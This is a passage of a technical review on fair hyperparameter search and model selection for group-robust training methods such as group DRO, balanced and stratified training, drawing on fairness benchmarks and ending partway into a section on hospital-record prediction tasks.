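A fair comparison needs at least a separate search for each method on each data set, because good settings do not carry over reliably. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) found that an image model trained on Waterbirds did better with higher learning rates, while BERT did better with lower ones on a small version of CivilComments. Tan, Hu and Zhang searched separately for every method on every data set in their benchmark of image models, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), and warned that fixed settings can bias a comparison.

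A finer option is to run a separate search for each way of dividing people into groups, such as by age, sex or race. This adds little computation for standard training, which doesn't use the groups. A researcher can train 20 configurations once, save the checkpoints and score them under all three divisions. The same search takes 60 runs with group DRO, because its loss weights depend on the groups.

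Tuning hyperparameters separately for age, sex and race can leave a developer with three models, each good for one attribute. A hospital that uses a single model for everyone needs one that works for all three. It can choose the model whose lowest score across all the age, sex and race groups is highest, although this ignores combinations such as older women.

The finest level is per-group search, where each group gets the configuration with the best validation score for that group. It applies to pooled models, which are trained on everyone's data, and to stratified training, where each group's model is trained only on that group's data.

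### Why groups may need different settings

A simple linear model shows why the right amount of regularisation depends on the group. Suppose that a developer fits a model with $d$ uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs to $n_g$ examples from group $g$. Training minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda \|\theta\|^2$, a penalty on the size of the parameters. If the true parameters are $\theta_g$ and the noise in the labels has variance $\sigma_g^2$, the penalty strength with the lowest expected error is

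$$\lambda_g^* = \frac{d\,\sigma_g^2}{n_g \, \|\theta_g\|^2}$$

The ideal penalty for a group with 100 examples is 100 times as strong as for an otherwise identical group with 10,000. Doubling the noise variance doubles the ideal penalty.

With 20 inputs and $\sigma_g^2 = \|\theta_g\|^2 = 1$, the best penalties are 0.2 for the small group and 0.002 for the large one. Using 0.002 for both raises the small group's avoidable error from 0.167 to 0.199, and using 0.2 for both raises the large group's from 0.002 to 0.029. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but they also benefit more from a stronger penalty when examples are few or noisy.

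The best stopping time can also depend on group size. With 100 examples per step, one epoch is 100 steps for the large group and a single step for the small one. If both groups train for the same number of epochs, the small group's model may barely have started learning. If both train for the same number of steps, the small group's model is trained on each of its examples 100 times as often as the large group's model, and may begin to memorise them. Noisy labels also make the direction of each step less reliable, which favours a lower learning rate or a larger batch.

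These differences are probably smaller in pooled training, where one model learns from everyone's data, but one group's validation score can still peak at a different epoch or configuration from another's.

### How to run a per-group search

1. Choose a list of configurations and use it for every group.
2. For pooled training, train one model per configuration. For stratified training, train one model per configuration for each group.
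3. Record the validation score $s_g(c)$ of every candidate $c$ on group $g$.
4. For each group, keep the candidate with the best score, $\hat{c}_g = \arg\max_c s_g(c)$.
5. Score that candidate on the group's test examples, and call the result $u_g$.

Each value $u_g$ is the best score the search found for group $g$. Together, these values form a reference point, which is the utopia point of DTO selection except that the scores come from fresh data. Validation scores would set the reference point too high, especially for small groups.

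Suppose that stratified training with three penalty strengths produces these accuracies, and ignore sampling error for simplicity:

| Penalty | Group A (90% of people) | Group B (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Strong | 0.84 | 0.81 |

A study that uses one penalty for both groups and chooses it by average accuracy will pick the weak penalty and report accuracies of 0.92 and 0.70 for stratified training. A group DRO model with accuracies of 0.89 and 0.79 then appears to beat stratified training by 9 points on the worst group. Searching for each group's penalty separately raises stratified training's accuracy on group B from 0.70 to 0.81 and keeps the other group at 0.92, which is better than group DRO for both groups.

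The reference point also shows whether better selection could help. No single candidate can have a worst-group validation score above the lowest of the groups' best scores. If that limit is 0.81 and worst-group selection already reaches 0.80, choosing differently among the same models can add at most 0.01, so the developer needs better data or training. The reference point can also supply the group-specific constants in the calibrated objective of Słowik and Bottou. It covers only the configurations tried, so a longer search or a better method may exceed it.

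### What per-group search costs

Pooled training needs little extra computation, because the developer scores the same models group by group. Stratified training multiplies the number of runs by the number of groups, but each run uses less data. If every run lasts the same number of epochs, the total number of examples processed is the same as in a pooled search.

The number of training runs does multiply when each group's model also learns from the other groups. In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) studied this approach as a way to help small groups. Their method trains a classifier for group $g$ on everyone, but gives people outside the group a weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\theta$ to 0 gives stratified training, and setting it to 1 gives pooled training. They chose $\theta$ for each group from 11 values by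 cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the data for scoring. By their count, this took 275 linear regressions per data set.

Their theory explains why the choice should differ between groups. Let $\Delta$ limit how much two groups can disagree about the difference in loss between any two classifiers. With $|\mathcal{C}|$ possible classifiers and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, their error bound favours ignoring outsiders altogether once

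$$n_g \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2} \ln \frac{2|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}$$

For 1,000 classifiers, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is about 2,100 examples. Estimates for smaller groups should also use data from the other groups, and should use more of it when the groups are alike.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on more than 40 public data sets, using an arbitrary two-valued feature as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. It improved results on many of them and worsened results on far fewer. When the separate models did not borrow from other groups' data, ordinary regression on everyone's data did significantly better than they did on a number of data sets, even though every group had at least 100 examples. Stratified training is therefore a poor baseline for small groups unless pooled models are also candidates.

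Selection noise is a more serious problem than computing time. Each group's configuration is chosen on its own validation examples, so a group with only 50 may get one that scored well by chance. A compromise is to choose one configuration for everyone, using a score that combines the groups' separate scores. In simulations, *Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations* (2021) found that choosing by the average of the group scores worked better than choosing by the average over all people. When the groups differed in size, the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence, was more robust than the ordinary mean.

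### When can a developer use a different model for each group?

Per-group search usually selects a different model for each group. Deploying them all, as a set of decoupled classifiers, requires knowing a person's group before making a prediction. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid this for tasks such as hiring. Group membership may also be unknown or ambiguous, and it is not obvious when to stop subdividing people.

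Using the group can still be justified. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. No single linear classifier can do better than chance for both groups at once, even with the group as an input, whereas two separate classifiers make no errors. They prove that the loss from using one model instead of separate ones can be at least a quarter for linear models and for decision trees of limited size. The case for separate models is weaker for large neural networks, which can represent separate rules within one model.

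*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) proposes two conditions for using separate classifiers for different groups, mainly in medicine. Rationality requires each group's classifier to be at least as accurate for that group as a pooled model that ignores group membership. Envy-freeness requires that no group would get more accurate predictions from another group's classifier. If both conditions hold, people who want accurate predictions have a reason to disclose their group truthfully.

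These conditions concern accuracy on new people, so small groups are again the difficulty. If $\hat{\epsilon}_g$ is the smallest advantage of group $g$'s classifier over the alternatives on the training data, both conditions hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ when every group has a positive advantage and

$$n_g \ge \frac{64 \ln |\mathcal{H}| + 4 \ln (2K^2/\delta)}{\hat{\epsilon}_g^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible classifiers and $K$ the number of groups. For 1,000 classifiers, four groups, $\delta = 0.05$ and a 10-point advantage, this comes to about 47,000 people per group. Few data sets are that large, so Ustun and colleagues also check the conditions on held-out data.

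Their procedure splits people by one attribute at a time, trains separate classifiers and rejects any arrangement that significantly disadvantages a group on the held-out data. Across five data sets, training a logistic regression for every group led to five significant violations on the test data, and the adaptive procedure with logistic regression also led to five. The adaptive procedure had none when they replaced logistic regression with a linear classifier that directly minimises the number of errors, so the choice of classifier seems to have mattered more than the adaptive splitting. A test on a small group can easily miss a real harm, so detecting no violations does not prove that no group was harmed.

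Training separate classifiers by one attribute can also harm smaller groups defined by that attribute and others. On census data about adults, Ustun and colleagues tested an earlier method with one classifier for men and another for women. The method violated envy-freeness among the 12 groups that combined gender, immigration status and marital status.

Researchers can still use per-group search to compute a reference point, which requires group labels only for the data in the study. Even if the law or the users rule out separate models, the reference point shows what each group loses under the shared model, but researchers should not present it as the result of a deployable method.

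### Equal trials or equal compute?

Giving every method 20 configurations is simple, but each configuration may take longer to train for some methods than for others. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model to find difficult examples and a second that gives them more weight. With 20 configurations each, it may use about twice as much computing time as standard training. If both had the same computing time, it would get about 10 configurations to standard training's 20, which lowers its score by 1.3 points in the normal example above.

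A developer with a fixed budget should care about equal compute, but equal trials make it easier to see how well each method responds to tuning. For standard training and group DRO, the two standards are nearly the same because an epoch takes about as long with either method. For methods that need more compute per epoch, a study should report results under both standards.

One set of runs can show the results at every budget. Suppose a researcher has trained $N$ configurations and ranked them from lowest to highest validation score. If $t_{(i)}$ is the test score of the configuration ranked $i$, a search over a random $k$ of them would give an expected test score of

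$$T_k = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}} \, t_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the probability that configuration $i$ has the highest validation score among the $k$. For four configurations with test scores of 70, 74, 78 and 80 in that order, the expected score is 75.5 for one attempt, 78.3 for two and 80 for all four. Plotting $T_k$ against $k$, or against computing time, shows whether a method wins only when it gets a long search.

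### Methods with extra hyperparameters

Some methods have more hyperparameters to tune than others. In *Joint Fairness Model*, the pooled model has one hyperparameter, the stratified model has one for each of the $K$ groups, and the proposed model has $K+2$. With four groups and five candidate values per hyperparameter, the pooled model needs 5 fits. The stratified model needs 20, because each group's penalty can be tuned separately. A full grid for the proposed model has $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations.

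Letting every method search its full grid favours the one with the most hyperparameters. The 2019 benchmark of Sagawa and colleagues had a mild form of this problem, because group DRO got eight attempts and balanced training got three. If configurations varied by 4 points, as in the example above, the extra attempts would give group DRO an advantage of about 2.3 points, a large part of its lead of 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA.

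Random search with a fixed number of trials is usually a better solution. Each trial draws a new value for every hyperparameter, so few trials are wasted on unimportant ones. A method with several sensitive settings will do worse under this rule, but its users would face the same difficulty in practice. For example, *Just Train Twice* reports a test in which worst-group accuracy was high when one of the method's settings was between 40 and 60 and fell outside that range.

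A method's authors may also recommend their own way of setting its extra hyperparameter. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) reported two versions of a rival DRO method, one tuned with the procedure from the rival's original paper and the other tuned by overall AUC, the rule the study applied to its other hyperparameters. Reporting both versions, rather than only the better one, shows readers how much the result depends on the tuning procedure.

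### Settings inherited from the baseline

To save computing time, researchers often tune standard training and reuse its learning rate, network size or weight decay for other methods. This favours standard training, because the shared settings were chosen to suit it. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues did this for group DRO in their 2021 study of health records, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, although they searched separately for each group in stratified training.

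Reusing hyperparameters tuned for standard training is especially risky for group DRO. *Just Train Twice* found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and more epochs than tuning for worst-group accuracy. Under those conditions, a network fits all its training data and the group weights stop mattering. A study that tunes standard training for average accuracy and reuses the settings for group DRO may therefore find that group DRO makes no difference, when suitable settings would have shown a gain.

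The opposite mistake is to train the baseline with the settings that suit the new method, such as the very short runs that badly harmed standard training on Waterbirds. Searching the shared hyperparameters separately for each method avoids both mistakes.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Many fairness methods have a setting that trades average accuracy for fairness, so each one offers a range of models. The choice of one model per method can then decide which method wins. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) compared four methods for predicting 28 professions from short biographies. One method, INLP, repeatedly removes group information from the text's representation, and the other three are adversarial. The scores below are distances from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness, so lower is better. Fairness here means similar true positive rates across groups.

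| Rule for choosing each method's model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Smallest distance (DTO) | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness within 10 points of the baseline's accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each method wins under one of these rules. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the rules other than DTO, because only DTO selects models by the quantity in the table and the others are meant for a different goal. But published studies have used all of these kinds of rule, so the problem arises in practice.

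Han and colleagues propose comparing the whole curve of each method's best trade-offs. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better whatever the user's priorities. If the curves cross, each method is better over some range. They also summarise each curve by the area under it, which puts DADV slightly ahead of A-ADV, at 44.5 to 44.0. A user who would never accept low accuracy can measure the area under only the acceptable part of the curve.

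For minimax fairness, a researcher can plot average accuracy against worst-group accuracy. This avoids rewarding models that close the gap between groups by doing worse on the better-off ones. The researcher should choose the models with the best trade-offs on validation data and plot their test scores, since models chosen on the test set would include some that scored well by chance.

Search budgets still matter when methods are compared by their curves. Adding candidates can improve the best trade-offs found on the validation data but never worsen them, so a method with 50 configurations has an advantage over one with 5. The area under the curve also gives weight to trade-offs that nobody may want, and a half-point difference on one data set is too small to rank two methods.

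### What Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz changed in 2020

Much of current practice comes from research on domain generalisation, where a model learns from several sources of data, or domains, and is then applied to a new one, such as learning from photographs and paintings and then classifying sketches. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued that an algorithm is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its hyperparameters, and asked researchers to label any result that used test data for selection.

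DomainBed is a testbed with nine algorithms, seven image data sets and three selection rules. The study that introduced it gave each algorithm 20 random configurations for every domain held out for testing. It repeated the entire process three times with new configurations, starting parameters and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all.

Repeating the whole search matters because one of two equally good methods can score higher just by drawing better configurations. If two identical methods each try 20 configurations whose scores have a spread of 4 points, their best models differ by about 2.4 points on average. Averaging over three searches reduces this difference to about 1.4 points. Retraining only the winning configuration with new random seeds does not capture this error.

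When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on held-out data from the training domains, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy, group DRO 65.5% and the best algorithm 67.2%. Standard training also beat earlier published results on several data sets, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Most of group DRO's deficit came from one data set, DomainNet, and without it the two methods were 0.4 points apart. These results are from 2020 and concern domains absent from training, so they provide little evidence about demographic groups present in the training data.

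The selection rule changed the ranking here too. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was a point behind standard training under that rule, but 0.3 points ahead when the selection used data from the test domain. That lead came almost entirely from a set of coloured digits, where IRM scored 70.2% and standard training scored 58.5%.

Later studies kept parts of this protocol. MEDFAIR and the benchmark of Yang and colleagues gave every method the same number of configurations, but Yang and colleagues retrained only the winning configuration instead of repeating the search. *PGrad* (2023) repeated the search three times but tried only two configurations each time, from a fairly narrow range. Tan and colleagues searched separately for each method but did not use a common selection rule. They used DTO to select the configuration for standard training, and a rule that favours smaller gaps without harm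 to either group for the other methods.

A smaller search can be enough if its ranges are well chosen. *SWAD* (2021) redesigned DomainBed's search space and cut the number of runs from 4,142 to 396. The average accuracy of standard training rose from 63.3% to 64.2%. The number of configurations alone is therefore a poor measure of tuning, and a fair study should also publish its ranges.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

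1. Before training, write down the groups, the main score, the selection rule and whether the deployed system may know a person's group.
2. Include standard training, balanced training and, if groups are large enough, stratified training. List every hyperparameter of every method.
3. Set ranges that include what each method is known to need, such as strong weight decay for group DRO. Use a few trial runs to check that the best values do not lie at the edge of a range, and widen it if they do.
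4. Give each method the same number of random configurations on each data set, for example 20. Search the shared hyperparameters afresh for each method, and record the computing time.
5. Save every group's validation score at every epoch. Let runs finish where possible, so that all selection rules can use the same checkpoints.
6. Apply the same rule to every method, for both checkpoints and configurations. If the smallest group has too few validation examples, use a less noisy rule for all of them.
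7. Repeat the whole search at least three times with new configurations, seeds and splits between training and validation data.
8. Compute the per-group reference point from the standard and stratified models, and label it as a reference if separate models are not allowed.
9. Use the test set once, after all choices are final. Report each group's score, the average, the trade-off curve and the expected score at smaller budgets.
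10. Credit a method with a win only if its lead over the best-tuned baseline is larger than the variation between repeated searches, and say whether it holds for equal compute as well as equal trials.

With 20 configurations and three repeats, each method needs 60 runs per data set. If the data are divided separately by age, sex and race, standard training still needs 60 runs, while balanced training and group DRO need 180 each. A team that can't complete all 420 runs should reduce the number of configurations for every method and keep the repeats.

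## Does group DRO win when the data contain a misleading cue?

Group DRO usually beats standard training when the data contain a misleading cue, even when both methods get the same hyperparameter search. But balanced training, which uses the same group labels, usually does about as well. The clear exception is MultiNLI, where few examples contain the cue and group DRO beat every other method by at least 8 points in a 2021 benchmark.

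### Seven methods with the same search

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues ran that benchmark in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, with ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. Besides standard training and group DRO, they tested five methods:

- group reweighting, which samples the training data so that every group appears equally often
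- group subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest
- class reweighting and class subsampling, which do the same with classes and need no group labels
- Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong

The researchers tried 50 random configurations per method on each data set and trained each configuration five times, for 7,000 runs in total. They varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, which had only 105 possible combinations for images and 75 for text, so 50 draws covered much of the range. For every method, they used worst-group validation accuracy to choose both the configuration and the epoch. They kept group DRO's step size at 0.1, and the search did not include the size adjustment $C$, which had helped group DRO on Waterbirds in the original study.

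The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | **72.0** | 78.4 |
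| Group subsampling | 85.6 | **89.1** | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | **86.9** | 87.1 | **78.0** | 69.9 | **80.5** |

Group DRO has the best average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, group DRO and group reweighting both average 81.3%, group subsampling 82.2% and standard training 75.5%. The differences among the three methods that train with group labels are statistically significant only on MultiNLI.

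Group subsampling did surprisingly well for a method that uses so little data. On Waterbirds it trained on 224 of the 4,795 images and had the highest score. On CelebA it trained on 5,548 of the 162,770 images and came within 1.3 points of group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data. They also question the usual advice to collect more data, at least when the goal is worst-group accuracy.

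### Why MultiNLI is different

Only about 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs contain one of the negation words that form the cue. Of those pairs, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. This correlation can mislead a model, but most pairs don't contain the cue, so even a model trained in the standard way has to learn other features.

Balancing removes the link between negation and contradiction entirely, but Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this is too drastic for such a mild cue and does more harm than good. Subsampling, for instance, keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can adjust more gently, because it raises a group's weight only while that group's loss is high.

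They add that reweighting has a similar effect to subsampling when training stops early, because the model has not yet seen many of the examples in the large groups. They give a formula for this. After $k$ random draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples the model has seen is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

For MultiNLI, the formula only weakly supports their explanation. The best reweighting configuration stopped after two epochs, or about 68,700 draws per group. By then, the model had trained on about 64% of the largest group, whereas subsampling keeps about 2% of it, yet the two methods scored within a point of each other. Repetition may have done more harm, because the model had also trained on each of the 1,521 pairs in the smallest group about 45 times. This would fit Sagawa and colleagues' view that balancing overemphasised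 the rare group on MultiNLI.

Group DRO's score on MultiNLI is consistent across studies, at 76% to 78% in this benchmark and in those of Sagawa and colleagues and Yang and colleagues.

### What selection and regularisation contributed

Two further analyses show how much these results depend on model selection and regularisation. In one, Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, as a developer without group labels for validation might. In the other, they considered only models with the weakest weight decay and no early stopping. They also reported the range of test scores across each method's five best configurations, which the last column averages over the four data sets.

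| | Worst-group accuracy | Drop if selected by average accuracy | Drop with weak regularisation | Range of the top five configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 15.6 points | 9.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 19.7 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 13.1 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 24.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
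| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 10.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 14.9 | 10.3 | 1.5 |

The selection rule affected worst-group accuracy more than the training method did. Replacing standard training with group DRO raised it by 7.0 points, while selecting models by average instead of worst-group accuracy lowered it by 10 to 24 points. A group DRO model selected by average accuracy scored 65.6%, below the 73.5% of standard training with worst-group selection. When group labels are unavailable, worst-class accuracy is usually a much better substitute than average accuracy, so the loss can be smaller.

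With weak regularisation, group subsampling reached 77.3% and group DRO 70.2%. This fits the theory that group weights lose their influence once a network can fit all its training data. Subsampling instead deletes examples from the large groups, including some that would have determined where the boundary between the classes lies, so it changes the result however long training lasts.

The researchers illustrate this with a linear classifier on synthetic data that have one reliable feature, one misleading feature and 1,200 noise features. With standard training, the classifier used the misleading feature for the large groups and memorised the small groups through the noise. With group subsampling, it relied on the reliable feature. Group reweighting had the same effect, but only if training stopped at the right time.

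Group DRO was among the methods least sensitive to the exact configuration. Its five best configurations were within 1.9 points of each other on every data set, compared with 6.2 points for standard training on Waterbirds and 15.7 for class reweighting on CivilComments. But these spreads cover only the top five of 50 configurations, and the bad ones can perform very badly.

Subsampling also makes the search faster. The median epoch took 5 minutes with group subsampling and 39 with group DRO, so a search with subsampling could have covered several times as many configurations in the same computing time.

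### More classes, more groups and several cues

Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes and one cue each. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained over 5,000 models to test standard training and eight alternatives on harder image data as well. They added three data sets:

- UrbanCars has two classes, eight groups and two cues at once.
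- SpuCoAnimals has four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs) and eight groups, with the background as the cue.
- SpuCoSun has four kinds of scene and 16 groups. The cue is a computer-generated object, such as a bagel or a golf ball, in the middle of the picture.

For each method, the researchers drew 16 random hyperparameter configurations and kept the three with the best worst-group validation accuracy. They retrained each of these with three random seeds and reported the best average across seeds. An alternative version of SpuCoSun has a cue that networks learn faster. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

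| | Standard training | Balanced training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.1 (0.7) | **88.1** (0.6) | 85.7 (0.8) |
| CelebA | 78.7 (2.1) | 88.6 (1.0) | **89.4** (0.1) |
| UrbanCars | 56.8 (5.6) | **82.7** (2.0) | 78.9 (2.6) |
| SpuCoAnimals | 39.0 (1.4) | **69.9** (0.1) | 67.1 (0.2) |
| SpuCoSun | 29.3 (1.4) | **69.9** (0.6) | 65.5 (2.3) |
| SpuCoSun, fast cue | 21.9 (3.5) | 64.4 (1.5) | **64.7** (1.8) |

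Group DRO beat standard training by 22 to 43 points on the new data sets, so its advantage over an equally tuned baseline can be very large. Balanced training did at least as well as group DRO on most of them. Joshi and colleagues write that balanced training had higher worst-group accuracy on every data set, but in their results group DRO is slightly ahead on CelebA and the fast version of SpuCoSun.

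The comparison is unusually clean because both methods drew equal numbers from each group and ended up with the same learning rate and weight decay on every data set. Apart from chance, the difference in their results should therefore come from group DRO's changing group weights, which seem to have done slightly more harm than good here.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that frequent changes in the group weights make training harder, especially with many groups. On SpuCoSun, each class has three small groups of equal size, but group DRO ended up weighting them very differently. The researchers think it probably overfitted one small group instead of learning features that serve all three. This can't happen on Waterbirds or CelebA, where they count only one small group per class.

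The results on SpuCoAnimals are weaker evidence than their small standard deviations suggest. The published search ranges contain nine combinations for each of the three methods in the table, compared with at least 24 for every other method. They also stop at a weight decay of 0.01, although balanced training and group DRO did best with a weight decay of 1 on all the other data sets. The validation set has 25 images in each small group, which gives a standard error of about 9 points at an accuracy of 70%. The three methods had the same search, but it may have missed better settings for group DRO and balanced training.

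On SpuCoSun, balanced training left little room for a better objective to improve worst-group accuracy. It reached 69.9% on the worst group with the cue present, while standard training reached 71.3% when the researchers removed the cue by masking the middle of every picture. For all the new data sets except UrbanCars, they trained only the last layer of a network that others had trained on images and captions, so the quality of that network also limited the result. SPARE, which infers the groups and then balances them, rose from 62.2% to 86.1% on SpuCoSun when they replaced the network with a vision transformer, a different type of image model.

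Careful tuning mattered throughout. The worst configuration in the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the best one's worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars, searching 16 configurations improved on previously published results by 23% on average and by up to 37%.

### How the Waterbirds baseline moved

Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds at default settings in Sagawa and colleagues' original experiments. It reached 63.7% in their benchmark, 85.5% in the 2021 benchmark and 80.1% in the 2023 benchmark. The table compares the three benchmarks, using group reweighting as the balanced method for 2021.

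| | Standard training | Group DRO's lead over standard training | Group DRO's lead over balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2019 | 63.7% | 27.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Waterbirds, 2021 | 85.5% | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Waterbirds, 2023 | 80.1% | 5.6 | −2.4 |
| CelebA, 2019 | 47.8% | 41.1 | 5.6 |
| CelebA, 2021 | 79.7% | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| CelebA, 2023 | 78.7% | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| MultiNLI, 2019 | 66.4% | 11.3 | 12.9 |
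| MultiNLI, 2021 | 67.6% | 10.4 | 8.4 |

Group DRO lost most of its lead on the two image data sets because the baseline improved, but it kept most of its lead on MultiNLI, where the baseline changed little.

Worst-group early stopping can't account for much of the change on Waterbirds. The 2019 benchmark already used it, along with three strengths of weight decay, and gained only 3.7 points over the default settings. This leaves a gap of about 22 points between the 2019 and 2021 benchmarks.

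Batch size is one likely cause. Sagawa and colleagues always used 128 images per step, while Idrissi and colleagues tried seven sizes from 2 to 128. The five best configurations they found for standard training on Waterbirds all used 8 or fewer. The best used 4 and stopped after about 257 epochs, or roughly 308,000 steps, compared with about 11,400 in the default 2019 run. Small batches also make each step noisier, which can act as regularisation.

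The learning rate is another candidate. Sagawa and colleagues paired each weight decay with one learning rate, so they tried three combinations on each image data set, whereas Idrissi and colleagues varied the two independently. On CelebA, both later benchmarks got their best results with a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 and the original batch size of 128. Sagawa and colleagues also tried that weight decay, but their 2019 paper gives two different learning rates for it, so it is unclear whether they tested this combination.

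Neither explanation fits the 2023 result on Waterbirds. Joshi and colleagues reached 80.1% with the same learning rate, weight decay, batch size and maximum number of epochs as the default run that gave 60.0% in 2019. Different pretrained weights, image processing or software could explain the gap, but none of the three studies tested this. A baseline score copied from another paper can be off by 20 points even when the listed hyperparameters match, so a fair comparison has to retrain the baseline in the same code.

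Group DRO's own score on Waterbirds fell from 91.4% in 2019 to 87.1% in 2021 and 85.7% in 2023. The missing size adjustment may explain part of this, so the later benchmarks could slightly understate what group DRO can do there. (Waterbirds also has no people in it, so it is at best indirect evidence about demographic groups.)

### Very small training sets

The data sets in these benchmarks have at least dozens of training images in every group, except UrbanCars, whose smallest group has about ten. In Delzer and Bender's 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the smallest group usually had eight. Four of the five data sets came in two versions, each with 800 training images and one or two groups of that size. The fifth, a collection of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, had 93 training images in its smallest group.

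For each of the nine cases, they trained one small image network (ResNet-18) from scratch and selected the checkpoint with the best overall validation accuracy. They then tried to correct each biased model with several methods, including group DRO, which updated the whole network, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrained only the last layer.

| Average over the nine cases | Biased model | DFR | Group DRO |
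|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four group accuracies | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% |

Group DRO had the higher worst-group accuracy in seven of the nine cases. It had the higher mean of the group accuracies in only five, although Delzer and Bender list just three exceptions.

Group DRO sometimes raised worst-group accuracy but lowered accuracy on the large groups. In Squares, a synthetic data set, the task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright, and the misleading cue is the brightness of the background. In the version with two tiny groups, the biased model was almost always right about the large groups and almost always wrong about the tiny ones. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, but the mean over all four groups was only 61.3%, so the two large groups averaged at most about 72%. In the version with one tiny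 group, the large groups kept their high accuracy, though the model became less confident about them.

The study is weak evidence that group DRO is the better method, because the comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender tried five strengths of weight decay for group DRO and none for DFR. To avoid giving DFR extra data, they retrained its last layer on images from the original training set, usually only 32, although its inventors recommend fresh images. In most cases the biased model already classified all the retraining images correctly, so DFR had almost nothing to learn from them.

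The study also does not show that group DRO's changing weights helped, since it includes no balanced training of the whole network. Part of the gain over the biased model may come from selecting the corrected models by their mean group accuracy. Chance also affects the results. When the researchers repeated the Squares experiment with inferred group labels that were almost all correct, group DRO's mean group accuracy changed from 61.3% to 64.2%.

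DFR often overtakes group DRO when it is given more data. Joshi and colleagues let DFR learn from a group-labelled validation set, and it beat group DRO by 4.9 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on UrbanCars and 1.8 on SpuCoSun. Group DRO was ahead by less than a point on CelebA and SpuCoAnimals.

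## Does group DRO help patient groups?

Group DRO has rarely improved predictions for patients grouped by age, sex or race. In the broadest comparison on hospital records, five versions of it almost never improved predictions for any group over standard training. On chest X-rays, no method beat balanced training. A 2026 study of prostate cancer reported gains for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, but it tried only one configuration and did not include balanced training.

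### Five predictions from hospital records

Pfohl and colleagues tested models on five prediction tasks from three databases. Three tasks covered 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals. For these, models predicted at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, stay at least seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. The other two tasks used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital, for 21,139 patients in the MIMIC-III database and 30,680 in eICU. The researchers grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

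Their baseline was standard training on everyone's data, with the stopping time and the configuration both chosen by average loss. They compared it with four alternatives:

- stratified training, with a separate search for each group
- balanced training, in which every batch contains equal numbers from each group
- worst-group selection, by either the worst group's loss or its AUC
- group DRO, in five versions

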